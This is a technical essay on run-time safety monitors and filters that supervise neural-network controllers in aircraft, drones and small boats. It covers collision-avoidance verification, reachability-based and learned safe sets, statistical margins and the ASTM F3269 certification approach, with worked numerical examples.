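Aircraft need protection from more than one danger. Suppose a drone is about to hit a hillside and can only clear it by entering forbidden airspace. Hook and Skoog use a separate monitor for each danger and a set of rules, which they call a "moral compass", to choose the recovery that avoids the worst consequence. Here, the rules would send the drone into the forbidden airspace. The separate monitors are easier to verify than one large program, but the selection rules then need careful checking. The alternative is to combine the checks, as Lockheed Martin has done in a system for fighters that avoids both the ground and other aircraft. It excludes any evasive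 manoeuvre that would fly the aircraft into the ground.

### A neural network in the pilot's place

The monitor predicts the recovery path from the aircraft's state, not from the pilot's intentions. So engineers can replace the pilot with a neural network without changing the proof, provided the calculation of x₊ accounts for every command the network can give between checks.

A safety filter changes what engineers must verify. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) applied American military airworthiness criteria to a neural network whose commands pass through a barrier-function filter. Verifying the network directly was impractical for two of the criteria they analysed, so they argued instead from evidence that the filter's model of the aircraft, its limits on disturbances and delays, and its mathematics are correct. The filter must also be able to satisfy all its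 constraints at once. Their argument covers only dangers that the constraints describe, so evidence that a filter prevents ground collisions does not show that the network won't let the aircraft run out of fuel.

In 2022 and 2023, machine-learning agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in tests run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), including dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA reported that the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights. Even if they had not had to take over on any of the programme's 21 test flights, the true intervention rate could be as high as one flight in seven under the 3/n rule.

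A second programme began flying in 2026. Military Embedded Systems' *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* reports that an AI agent controls the aircraft. D'Urso's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) describes the tests as "human-on-the-loop", meaning a person supervises and can step in. These flights are good evidence that a learned controller can fly a fighter, but a human supervisor provides no formal guarantee. Cofer, Sattigeri and colleagues came closer to the arrangement described here in *Flight Test of a Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Run-Time Assurance* (2022), in which automatic monitors supervised the network.

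### Advice from a table

Unlike terrain, another aircraft may manoeuvre. Airliners carry equipment that issues instructions to climb or descend when there is a risk of collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration has developed a new generation of this equipment, ACAS X, which selects its instructions from a large table that engineers compute in advance.

The version for airliners describes each encounter by the height difference, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they are close horizontally, and the previous advice. For each such state s and possible advice a, the table contains an expected cost:

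Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

The first term is the immediate cost, which is very high for a near collision, small for disturbing the pilot, and somewhat larger for reversing earlier advice. The sum adds the future cost from each possible next state s′, weighted by its probability P, assuming the best advice a′ from then on. The computer starts with the states where the aircraft meet and works backwards. In flight, the equipment looks up the current state and gives the advice with the lowest cost.

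This method minimises an average, so it has the same weakness as a crash penalty. If a collision is unlikely enough, the best policy may be to issue no alert.

### What the proofs found

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out the conditions under which a piece of advice is safe and proved them correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. They then compared the table with those conditions instead of trying to prove each entry correct.

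For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and will be within 500 ft of each other horizontally in t seconds. A near collision means that they are also within 100 ft vertically. One pilot receives the advice to climb at 25 ft/s (1,500 ft per minute), reacts after 5 s and accelerates upwards at 8 ft/s². The height gained is

25(t − 5) − 25²/(2 × 8) = 25(t − 5) − 39 ft

With 11 seconds to go, the aircraft gains 111 ft and the advice is safe, but with 10 seconds to go it gains only 86 ft. If this climb is the table's only advice at that point, the comparison produces a counterexample.

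Jeannin and colleagues found states in which the real system's advice conflicted with their theorem. Such a conflict does not always mean a collision, because the system can change its advice every second. In the example, it could tell the pilot to climb faster. The group therefore worked out when later advice could still make an encounter safe. They worked closely with the system's developers, who could examine such cases before aircraft carried the equipment.

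The theorem assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed and that the pilot follows the advice within the stated limits, so it does not cover a sudden climb by the other aircraft.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

ACAS Xu, a version for drones, also advises turns. Its table took up more than 2 GB, too much for some aircraft computers. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the costs in the table, reducing storage by a factor of about 1,000. An early prototype used 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft reach the same height.

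An engineer can check a table one entry at a time, but a network also gives an answer for every point between the entries. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a program called *Reluplex* to check all those points at once. Each of a network's 300 units outputs zero or its input, whichever is larger. For any given set of units at zero, checking the network is a simple linear problem. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, about 10⁹⁰, so the program splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to.

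They tested ten properties, such as "if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn". The program proved most of them, ran out of time on one, and found violations of others. In one violation, the aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn. The network should have either continued that advice or declared the aircraft clear of conflict, but for some inputs it did neither.

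Such a proof covers every input in a region, which testing cannot do. But it covers only one piece of advice at a time, and avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them. Suppose a network alternates every second between advising a right turn and a left turn. Each piece of advice might satisfy its property while the drone flies almost straight ahead into the other aircraft.

Later work therefore added the aircraft's motion. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, calculated every way an encounter could develop and proved that some networks modelled on ACAS X avoid all collisions, within stated limits on how the aircraft move. They found unsafe encounters when they relaxed those limits. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, found that the early ACAS Xu prototype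 allowed collisions even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder flying straight. Katz and colleagues had proved many of their properties for that same prototype. Proofs about a network's individual outputs are therefore weak evidence that it prevents collisions.

### Checking the proof's model in flight

Even a proof about the whole encounter depends on its model of how aircraft move. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe how to derive a run-time check from that model. At each step, the monitor checks whether any behaviour the model allows could lead from the last measured state to the new one. If so, the proof still applies to what has happened; otherwise, the aircraft needs a fallback. They also derive a check on each command before it takes effect, and a check that allows for limited disturbances in the near future.

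In the earlier example with 11 seconds to go, suppose the other aircraft starts to climb five seconds before the two meet, accelerating at 3 ft/s². It gains 37 ft by the time they meet, so the separation shrinks from 111 ft to 74 ft, a near collision. The climb violates the model, which requires the other aircraft's vertical speed to stay constant. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.5 ft/s, two readings can differ by up to 1 ft/s without any real change. After one second the real change is 3 ft/s, so the monitor detects the violation with four seconds left.

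That may not be enough. If a pilot takes three seconds to respond to new advice to climb at 42 ft/s, the aircraft gains only 4 ft more and the separation is 78 ft. If the autopilot responds in 0.2 s, the separation is 104 ft, which is just enough. A monitor like this can detect that a guarantee no longer holds, but designers must leave enough margin for the fallback to work afterwards.

The monitor also needs trustworthy measurements. The F-16 in South Korea displayed a false horizon with no failure warning, and a check that used only the faulty instrument might have detected no fault. Hook and Skoog include tests for consistency between different measurements. They also add a second switch for when the data become unreliable, so that some of the safety monitors can keep working in an emergency. A drone with a learned controller needs this option more than a fighter does. When a supporting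 subsystem fails, Auto GCAS turns off and leaves the pilot in control, but on the drone that would leave the untrusted network in sole control.

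## Drones and small boats whose safe set has to be estimated

The F-16's ground-collision system can rely on one fixed recovery manoeuvre because there is usually open sky above the aircraft. A small drone flying between trees has no manoeuvre that is always safe, and a gust can push it sideways mid-manoeuvre. A small boat among moorings in a current has the same problem. Filters for these vehicles therefore need an estimate of the safe set.

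### The worst margin from each state

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, the grid method mentioned in the first section, computes a *value function* V(x) for every state x. Let g(x) be the distance from x to the nearest obstacle, negative if the vehicle has hit it. V(x) is the smallest value g would reach, starting from x, if the vehicle always used the best command and the wind always took the worst value within its assumed limits. The vehicle can stay safe if V(x) is positive, but the wind can force a collision if V(x) is zero or less.

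*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) gives the step-by-step form of this definition. With wind w added, it is

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

The value is therefore the smaller of the present distance and the value after the best next command in the worst wind. The computer sets V equal to g in every cell of a grid, then applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. This is the backward search from the delivery-drone example, with distances in place of safe and unsafe labels.

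Suppose a drone is 2 m from a wall and flying towards it at 3 m/s. It can brake at 4 m/s², and the wind may push it towards the wall at up to 1 m/s². In the worst case, it slows at only 3 m/s² and needs 1.5 m to stop, so V is 0.5 m. The filter checks each command by calculating V after the next step, here 0.1 s:

| Command | Worst speed after 0.1 s (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | V (m) | Result |
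|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 3.1 | 1.695 | 1.602 | 0.09 | admit |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 3.3 | 1.685 | 1.815 | −0.13 | replace |

When the controller's command would bring V to zero or below, the filter replaces it with the command that gives the highest V. The filter does not intervene before then, whereas a barrier function slows the vehicle gradually.

The guarantee covers only the disturbances included in the calculation. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) describes a test in which a four-legged robot had to avoid a small drone. The model assumed that the drone kept a constant heading and speed. When the real drone turned into the robot's path, the robot collided with it while using a Hamilton–Jacobi filter.

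### Why a grid is not enough

The wall example has only two state variables, distance and speed. A quadrotor has twelve: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. With 50 grid points per variable, the number of cells is

- 50³ = 125,000 for three variables
- 50⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ for six, enough for a boat's position, heading and three speeds
- 50¹² ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ for a quadrotor.

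At four bytes per cell, the quadrotor's table would take up about a billion terabytes.

Faster computers help only with small problems. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) reports solving a three-variable problem with 51 points per variable in 9 ms on one graphics card, while a four-variable problem takes 0.22 s. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of cells, twelve variables would take about 300,000 years. Weekly and Bayen write that they "only move the constants" of this exponential growth. The speed is still useful for simple models, because a drone could recalculate its safe set whenever the wind changes instead of relying on one computed before take-off.

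Engineers can also apply the method to part of the problem. *SEAL* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate how far wind can push a quadrotor off its planned path, and reports flights on a real drone. But if the safe set has to cover the quadrotor's full motion, engineers must estimate it another way.

### Learning the value function

A neural network can replace the grid. It estimates V from a state, and training penalises estimates that violate the equation the true V satisfies. Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025), in *MADR*, also trained their network on simulated flights in which a planner searched for the best commands against the worst wind. Training took 4.2 hours for a quadrotor with 13 state variables, four of them for orientation. The learned policy kept the drone safe in 98.9% of 100,000 simulated flights towards a pillar in wind, compared with 86.6% for an earlier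 method.

Teoh and colleagues compared networks with a grid solution for a six-variable chase between two wheeled robots. The unsafe set filled 7.5% of the region they examined. An ordinary network marked only 4.6% as unsafe, so it classified at least 39% of the unsafe states as safe. Their own network marked 7.8%, slightly more than necessary.

The ordinary training method does not favor cautious errors over unsafe ones. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, warn that a network trained for many obstacle layouts can therefore give wrong results for rare ones without any sign of error. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports that two earlier methods failed to learn a valid safe set for a quadrotor flying through a gap in a wall.

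*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) changes the training so that the network aims slightly below the true value, V. It also proves a way to correct a finished network. Suppose the network's output never exceeds g and violates the equation by at most δ on the unsafe side. Then every truly unsafe state has an estimated V of δT or less, where T is how far ahead the calculation looks, so treating all states at or below that threshold as unsafe includes every truly unsafe one. With δ at 0.05 m/s and T at 2 s, the extra margin is 10 cm. But δ has to hold at every state, and engineers can test only a finite number. Givens and colleagues acknowledge that the result is then only a probabilistic estimate.

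### Correcting the learned value during operation

Another option is to measure the network's errors while the vehicle is moving. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this with *Adaptive Conformal Filtering*. The method is based on *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that turns a predictor's past errors into a margin for its next prediction. The usual version assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is untrue of successive moments in a drive or flight, so the method uses a version that keeps adjusting the margin.

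Slightly simplified, each step works as follows:

1. The network predicts the safety value that the controller's action will lead to.
2. The filter subtracts a margin q, based on how far earlier predictions turned out too high.
3. If the result is at least a threshold ε, the action passes. Otherwise, a learned safe policy takes over.
4. After the step, the filter compares the prediction with a new estimate from the state the vehicle has reached, and adjusts q.

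The designer chooses a target error rate α, such as 20%. A working rate αₜ starts near the target and changes after each step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction was too high by more than q, and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, each error lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one prediction in five is wrong, so the long-run error rate settles at 20%.

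Suppose the filter has recorded 100 past shortfalls. With αₜ at 0.2, it sets q to the 81st smallest, say 0.6. Subtracting q from a predicted value of 0.9 leaves 0.3, which passes a threshold of 0.1. Three errors in a row lower αₜ to 0.08, and q rises to about the 93rd smallest shortfall, say 1.1. The same prediction now leaves −0.2, which fails the threshold, so the safe policy takes over.

Both test vehicles were simulated cars that used camera images. One moved at constant speed and could only steer, and the other came from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safety tests. The table shows the share of steps on which the learned safety value was too low, with α set to 20%.

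| Test | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered car, same motion as in training | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Steered car, random changes in speed | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Steered car, random changes in steering | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Steered car, both | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Safety Gymnasium car | 28.7% | 14.0% | 3.6% |

The adaptive margin led to fewer violations than the fixed threshold in every test. On the Safety Gymnasium car, it reached no fewer goals than the fixed threshold, though both filters cut the number of goals per run from about six to just over one. The table counts violations according to the network, not collisions, so it misses any unsafe state that the network wrongly rates as safe.

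Huriot and colleagues call this "a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee". The proof limits the average error rate over a long run but doesn't rule out an error at any particular step. It also applies to the learned value, and nobody has proved that the learned safe policy is safe. When the value is low, the vehicle may still be able to avoid a collision.

### Sampling backup plans

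A filter can avoid the value function by searching for a safe plan at every step. The predictive filter on the model ship searched by optimisation, which can fail when obstacles separate the safe routes. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) instead generate hundreds of random plans and simulate them all.

The filter first predicts where the controller's command would take the vehicle. It then checks 757 plans from that point, each ending in a complete stop. If at least one avoids every obstacle, the filter passes the command and stores the best plan. If none does, the vehicle follows the plan stored earlier.

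Park and colleagues make two claims about this filter. The safety claim involves no probability and is proved by the same induction as for other filters that store a stopping maneuver. It requires a safe plan at the first step, an exact model of motion, a planning period longer than the stopping time, and a vehicle that remains safe once stopped.

The probabilistic claim is about *restrictiveness*, meaning how readily the filter overrides the controller. The number of plans must satisfy

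N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

With ε at 0.1 and β at 10⁻¹⁶, the formula gives N = 757. If the filter intervenes, no more than 10% of the plans it could have drawn were safe, except with probability β. This N is larger than the guarantee needs, because if more than 10% were safe, the chance of missing them in all 757 independent draws would be below 0.9⁷⁵⁷, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Using fewer plans would make the filter intervene more often but would not weaken the safety claim.

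Park and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated ground robot and on simulated cars at a junction without traffic lights. A learned controller drove the cars.

| Cars at the junction | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Cases in which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 12% | 0% | 21% |
| 5 | 15% | 0% | 38% |

There were no collisions with the filter in the 100 cases per row, as expected from the proof, since the filter's model matched the simulator. With five cars, the filter intervened in at least 23 cases that would have ended safely without it.

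A drone or boat would have more trouble meeting the conditions. If wind accelerates a drone by 0.5 m/s² more than the model allows, the drone ends a two-second plan 1 m from where it should be. A boat still drifts with the current after its propeller stops, so its plans would need to end in a state it can actively hold. The filter would also need margins for these errors, which the published proof does not include.

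### Searching a trained network for unsafe regions

In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) begin by recording the sensor readings and actions that led to collisions during training. For each collision, they define a small range of similar readings and an action the network should not choose there. For example, a boat should not turn left when the coast is close on its left.

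A program like Reluplex could check whether the network ever breaks such a rule within the range. But an exact check can take far too long, and a single yes or no doesn't show how widespread the problem is. Marzari and colleagues therefore use *probabilistic enumeration*, which identifies the parts of the range where the network misbehaves, with high statistical confidence. They remove these parts from the safe set and build a barrier function from what remains:

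h = ‖p − p_obs‖² − d²

Here p is the vehicle's position, p_obs is the position of a detected obstacle, and d is a required distance that depends on sensor precision and the unsafe regions. As with the cruise controller, a quadratic program then corrects the network's speed and turning commands.

The boat was tested only in simulation, with drift, sensor noise and external disturbances. The physical tests used a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, indoors. In simulation, the filter eliminated collisions for both vehicles in evaluations of 100 trajectories. On the physical robot, it cut the collision rate from 24.9% to zero and raised the success rate from 72.7% to 100%. Those averages come from ten trajectories, and ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about one in four, roughly the rate without the filter.

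The guarantee is weaker than a barrier function normally provides. The search covers only situations similar to collisions in training and can miss an unsafe region. Marzari and colleagues' argument that the remaining set is valid concerns its shape, not whether a drifting boat with limited thrust always has a command that keeps it inside. They also compared the complete filter only with no filter, so it is unclear how much the search improved on an ordinary distance limit.

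### A real drone in changing wind

Some related methods have flown on real drones. Teoh and colleagues had two Crazyflies, hand-sized quadrotors, chase each other under learned policies. On average, the pursuer kept the other drone inside the capture zone for 12% to 26% of a three-minute flight, depending on its strategy. The flights are evidence that the network can control real drones, but not that it can keep them apart.

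*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of wind and payload changes. Its filter is a barrier function with a changing model of the drone's motion. The filter stores 250,000 possible combinations of sideways forces. Fifty times a second, it finds the combination that would have best predicted the last three movements and uses it in the barrier condition. Data from before a sudden gust are therefore gone within 0.06 s. A gust that accelerates the drone at 3 m/s² moves it only about 5 mm in that time.

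A fan blew a Crazyflie drone towards an obstacle as the drone flew past it. The drone crossed the safety boundary in six of eight runs with a fixed model that ignored wind, and in none of eight with the changing model. If the two filters were equally safe, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 250 times. However, eight runs without a crossing are still compatible with a failure rate of 31%.

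In another test, the drone hovered beside the obstacle with a weight swinging from a rope, which the researchers then cut. The changing model handled the swinging weight, but the fixed model failed before they could cut the rope.

The guarantee holds only if one of the stored models is at least as pessimistic as reality, the filter keeps that model, and some command satisfies the barrier condition. On the real drone, the filter used only the best-fitting model, which may not be pessimistic enough. It also received positions from motion-capture cameras and supervised a conventional controller.

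A filter that always plans for the worst wind doesn't depend on recent data, but it may keep the drone from reaching its goal. AL-Sunni and colleagues tested one in simulation. The drone avoided all the obstacles by flying out of the test area within 0.35 s, and it never reached the goal. With their own filter, the drone reached the goal safely from all 26 starting points.

*Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that a real quadrotor avoided every obstacle in a cluttered hallway, but its barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero because of model errors and changing observations.

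### What a small chance per step means over an hour

Suppose a filter has a one-in-a-million chance of passing an unsafe command at each step. At 50 steps a second, an hour of flight has 180,000 steps. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^180,000 ≈ 16.5%

To get this down to one in a million per hour, the chance per step would have to be about 5.6 × 10⁻¹².

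Failures are rarely independent, because a gust, a blinded camera or an unfamiliar obstacle affects many steps in a row. In the next table, the chance of failure stays at one in a million per step and only the grouping of failures changes.

| Grouping of failures | At least one unsafe command in an hour | At least ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16.5% | Practically zero |
| Bursts lasting one second (50 steps) | 0.36% | 0.36% |
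| Every step of a flight or none | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

If one bad command is enough to cause a crash, the flight is safer when bad commands cluster than a calculation that assumes independence suggests. However they are grouped, the chance of a crash cannot exceed 18%, the sum of the probabilities of a bad command at each step. But a single bad command lasts only 0.02 s, and a small margin may absorb it. If a crash takes ten bad commands in a row, assuming independence gives practically no risk, while assuming one-second bursts gives one crash in about 280 hours.

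Dependence also makes testing slower. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate of one in a million per step takes three million independent steps, or about 17 hours of flight. If conditions change only once a second, each second counts as roughly one trial, and the same evidence takes 35 days of flight.

The conformal guarantee limits the rate of wrong predictions, not crashes, so it can't be used as a crash rate in this calculation. With α at 20%, it would allow about 36,000 wrong predictions in the hour, most of them probably harmless. Huriot and colleagues' cars did much better than that limit, but the proof does not guarantee that performance.

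Hard guarantees no longer hold once the wind exceeds its assumed limit, so in practice they may be no safer overall than soft ones. But their assumptions are easier to check. Engineers can measure gusts without risking a drone, just as they can test a car's brakes on a rig. To find out how often a learned safety value is wrong, they need to know which states are truly unsafe, and they can't compute that on a grid for a quadrotor.

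An error rate measured on random states can also understate how often the filter fails in use, because the controller influences which states the drone reaches. Suppose a network misjudges 1% of states, and its errors include labeling as safe a gap between two trees that is too narrow for the drone. If the shortest route goes through that gap, a controller rewarded for speed will head for it on every flight, and the filter will let it through.

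## Approval of drones with learned functions

Aviation authorities judge software largely by how its developers wrote and checked it. A neural network fits this approach badly because it comes from training rather than from a programmer working from requirements. Drone makers can instead leave the network unassured and build a small, conventionally assured safety system around it. ASTM International describes this approach in F3269, its standard for run-time assurance.

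### Why a network is hard to trace

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. Its levels of rigour run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to D, for software whose failure would have minor effects. Developers write high-level requirements, break them into detailed ones, and write code that implements those. At the stricter levels, each piece of code must trace back to a requirement.

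If a drone must return home when its battery falls below 25%, an auditor can find the line of code that compares the charge with 25%, and the tests at 24% and 26%. Code that traces to no requirement is suspicious because it may do something nobody asked for.

A learned route planner might contain 100,000 trained numbers, and each may affect almost every decision. Nobody could explain what a value of 0.0731 contributes to safe flight, even if engineers listed every number as a requirement so that all the code traced to one. An auditor also could not find and delete unwanted behaviour, because it is not contained in a separate line of code.

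Measuring test coverage doesn't help much either. At level C, tests must execute every statement in the program. The program that runs a network mostly repeats the same few multiplications and additions, so a single test can execute all of it and reveal almost nothing about how the drone flies.

### What F3269 adds

The current edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* is F3269-21 (2021). It uses the same arrangement as the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, plus a component that checks incoming data.

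| Component | Task | Assured? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex Function | Normally controls the drone; here, the learned function | No |
| Input Manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only data that the other components may trust | Yes |
| Safety Monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects which function is in control | Yes |
| RTA Switch | Passes on the output of the selected function | Yes |
| Recovery Function | Keeps the drone in a safe state | Yes |

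A component is "assured" when there is enough evidence that it meets the level of rigour set by a safety assessment. In *ASTM F3269*, an account of the standard's drafting, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that the four assured components need the level that the learned function's task would otherwise require. If an error in route planning could be catastrophic, all four need level A. The recovery function may perform worse than the learned one, but it must work safely wherever the learned one operates.

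The developer can leave the learned function unassured and retrain it with less need to repeat the approval. Nagarajan and colleagues also note that the function need not be treated as a complete black box, so the developer may get partial credit for assurance work already done.

The standard sets two kinds of limit. The drone must never cross the *predefined bounds*, and crossing one counts as a failure of the whole safety system. The *trigger threshold* lies inside these bounds and leaves enough room for recovery. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison with the 2017 edition, shows how the earlier text divided the time needed into reading the sensors, deciding, starting the recovery and completing it.

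Designers must also check *coverage*, meaning that every condition in which the learned function will operate has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery that works. Where either is missing, they must add it or forbid the drone from operating in that condition.

ASTM still listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026. Publication alone does not make the standard an accepted means of compliance, and ASTM's page for it lists no authority that accepts it as one. A software specialist from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) helped write the new edition and contributed an example, but that doesn't mean the agency accepts it. An applicant therefore has to agree on its use with the relevant authority.

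### A delivery drone with two limits

Suppose a learned function plans the route of a multirotor delivery drone and steers it around obstacles. A conventional autopilot limits the drone's ground speed to 15 m/s, and the drone can brake at 3 m/s² even with a full load and the strongest permitted tailwind. Braking starts up to 0.5 s after a sensor reading, and the estimated position may be off by up to 5 m.

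As in the seabed example, the distance from the limit at which the recovery must start is the sum of the distance covered during the delay, the braking distance and the position error:

7.5 + 37.5 + 5 = 50 m

F3269 also permits a threshold that changes during flight. At 5 m/s, a threshold of about 12 m is enough, so the drone could deliver to a house 30 m inside the limit. A fixed threshold of 50 m would prevent this delivery.

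| | Geographic limit | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined bound | Edge of the permitted area | 5 m from any obstacle |
| Monitor inputs | Position, ground speed, stored map of the area | Lidar distances, ground speed, lidar health checks |
| Switching margin at 15 m/s | 50 m from the edge | 51 m from the obstacle, including 1 m of lidar error |
| Recovery | Brake and hover, then fly back inside | Brake and hover, then return along the route just flown |
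| Main evidence | Braking tests, position errors measured between buildings, map checks | Braking tests, detection rates for wires, branches and glass |

The developer also needs conventional evidence for the code of all four assured components, including the longest time each can take to run. Another useful test is to replace the learned function with a program that deliberately flies the drone at the edge from every direction. The safety system should prevent every crossing, because its guarantee does not depend on what the learned function does. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 varied attempts without a crossing would put the failure rate below one in 1,000 attempts of that kind.

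If fog limits the lidar's detection range to 30 m, a drone flying at 15 m/s cannot brake in time to avoid an obstacle. The coverage rule then requires it to slow to 10.6 m/s or stay on the ground.

Both limits restrict the same flight path, so they belong in one safety system with two monitors. ASTM allows several separate systems only if they do not compete to control the same output. Here both monitors select braking, which avoids most conflicts. A third monitor for approaching aircraft would be harder to add, because braking to a hover in front of a helicopter is not safe. The designers would then need selection rules like Hook and Skoog's.

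They also need a rule for returning control. If the learned function got control back as soon as the drone was 51 m from the edge, it might steer the drone straight out again and lose control once more. Nagarajan and colleagues call this rapid switching *chattering*. One remedy is to wait until the drone is 80 m inside and the learned function proposes a route that stays there. The 2017 edition suggested treating repeated recoveries in one flight as a possible sign that the complex function is malfunctioning.

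### When the monitor shares a sensor

Suppose the learned function and the monitor use the same satellite receiver, and reflections from tall buildings shift its reading by 80 m. The reading puts the drone 60 m inside the limit when it is actually 20 m outside. The learned function therefore carries on and the monitor does not intervene, even though both programs and the switch are working as designed.

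This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables both the function and its protection. The braking calculation was correct, but it assumed a position error of at most 5 m.

A second receiver of the same type helps less than it seems to, because some faults affect both. Suppose each receiver gives a badly wrong position once in 10,000 flights, and one in 20 of these faults has a shared cause, such as jamming or the same tall buildings. Both then fail together once in 200,000 flights, 500 times as often as if their faults were independent. A third identical receiver would hardly reduce this rate.

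The Input Manager can catch some of these errors by comparing independent measurements with a model of how the drone moves. If the position jumps by 80 m in one second, the reading must be wrong, because the drone cannot exceed 15 m/s. An error that grows by 0.5 m/s is much harder to detect. It reaches 80 m in under three minutes without implying an impossible speed, and cheap motion sensors can drift by as much. Matching camera images of the ground to a stored map is a better check, because it fails for different reasons.

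The recovery function may depend on the same receiver. A drone that uses satellite positions to hover will drift if those positions are wrong. When the position is in doubt, the drone needs a recovery that does not rely on satellites, such as descending while using a downward-facing camera to avoid moving sideways.

### A monitor generated from formulas

Checking one sensor against another is already standard practice for detecting nearby aircraft. Many aircraft broadcast their positions over ADS-B, but the broadcasts can be wrong or forged. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues describe a monitor that confirms each broadcast with a second sensor before the software may act on it. They wrote the monitor in RTLola, a formal language for checking data streams.

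The rules come from an existing standard for detect-and-avoid systems. The two sensors must agree to within 0.25 nautical miles (463 m) in distance and 200 ft in altitude, and the monitor must repeat the check every ten seconds. The standard derives its error allowance from six sources:

√(185² + 185² + 69² + 77² + 185² + 145²) ≈ 367 m

These are the errors, in metres, in the two aircraft's positions, the second sensor, two delays and the data processing. Simply adding them would give 846 m. The smaller figure assumes that the errors are independent, so a shared cause could make the real error larger than the allowance.

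An RTLola program defines new data streams from incoming ones and raises an alarm when a condition fails. For example, one formula counts the ADS-B messages received in the last ten seconds and raises an alarm if there are none. Before generating code, the compiler checks the formulas for circular dependencies and calculates how much memory the monitor needs. It then produces readable Rust code, with comments that link each part to its formula.

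A monitor compiled from a formula fits DO-178C much better than a neural network does. The rule in plain English is the high-level requirement, the formula is the detailed requirement, and the compiler generates the code from it. Torens and colleagues argue that this process meets many of the standard's objectives, including traceability, almost automatically. Their article analyses how such a monitor could gain approval but does not report that one has.

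A formula can still misstate the requirement. Under one rule, the bearing error must not exceed 0.8° when the other aircraft is more than 14 nautical miles away. The published formula is true when the error is greater than 0.8°, and the alarm sounds when the formula is false. A monitor built from this formula would therefore raise an alarm for small errors and ignore large ones. The sample of generated code also omits brackets from its formula, so at one nautical mile it would calculate about −78° instead of 14°. These may be slips in preparing the article, and simple tests would reveal them, but they show why engineers still have to test a generated monitor against the original requirements.

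The design has no separate recovery function. If the monitor cannot confirm a broadcast, it restricts the avoidance software, for example to vertical manoeuvres, or turns off its warnings. This is reasonable when a pilot is looking out of the window, but a delivery drone has no pilot on board and would still need a separate recovery function.

### When the recovery destroys the aircraft

Switching to a recovery mode can itself cause the loss of an aircraft. In ALAADy, the German Aerospace Center's study of a cargo drone, the safety system ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. Suppose a learned function would take the drone outside that area once in 10,000 flights, and the monitor raises a false alarm once in 1,000. If every alarm ended the flight, the safety system would destroy ten drones that would have stayed inside the area for each one it rightly stopped.

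A drone that cuts its motors at the geographic limit can still land outside it. Flying at 15 m/s and 60 m above the ground, the delivery drone can land 65 m beyond the limit, allowing for the delay and the position error but not for wind or drag. A parachute softens the impact but lets the wind carry the drone further. At a descent rate of 5 m/s from the same height, a wind of 8 m/s would carry it 96 m.

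The worst real example of an automatic correction going wrong is MCAS, a function on Boeing's 737 MAX that was meant to push the nose down when the wing was at too steep an angle to the airflow. In 2018 and 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor activated it repeatedly, and two airliners crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS was ordinary software rather than a learned function, and conventional development did not prevent the accidents.

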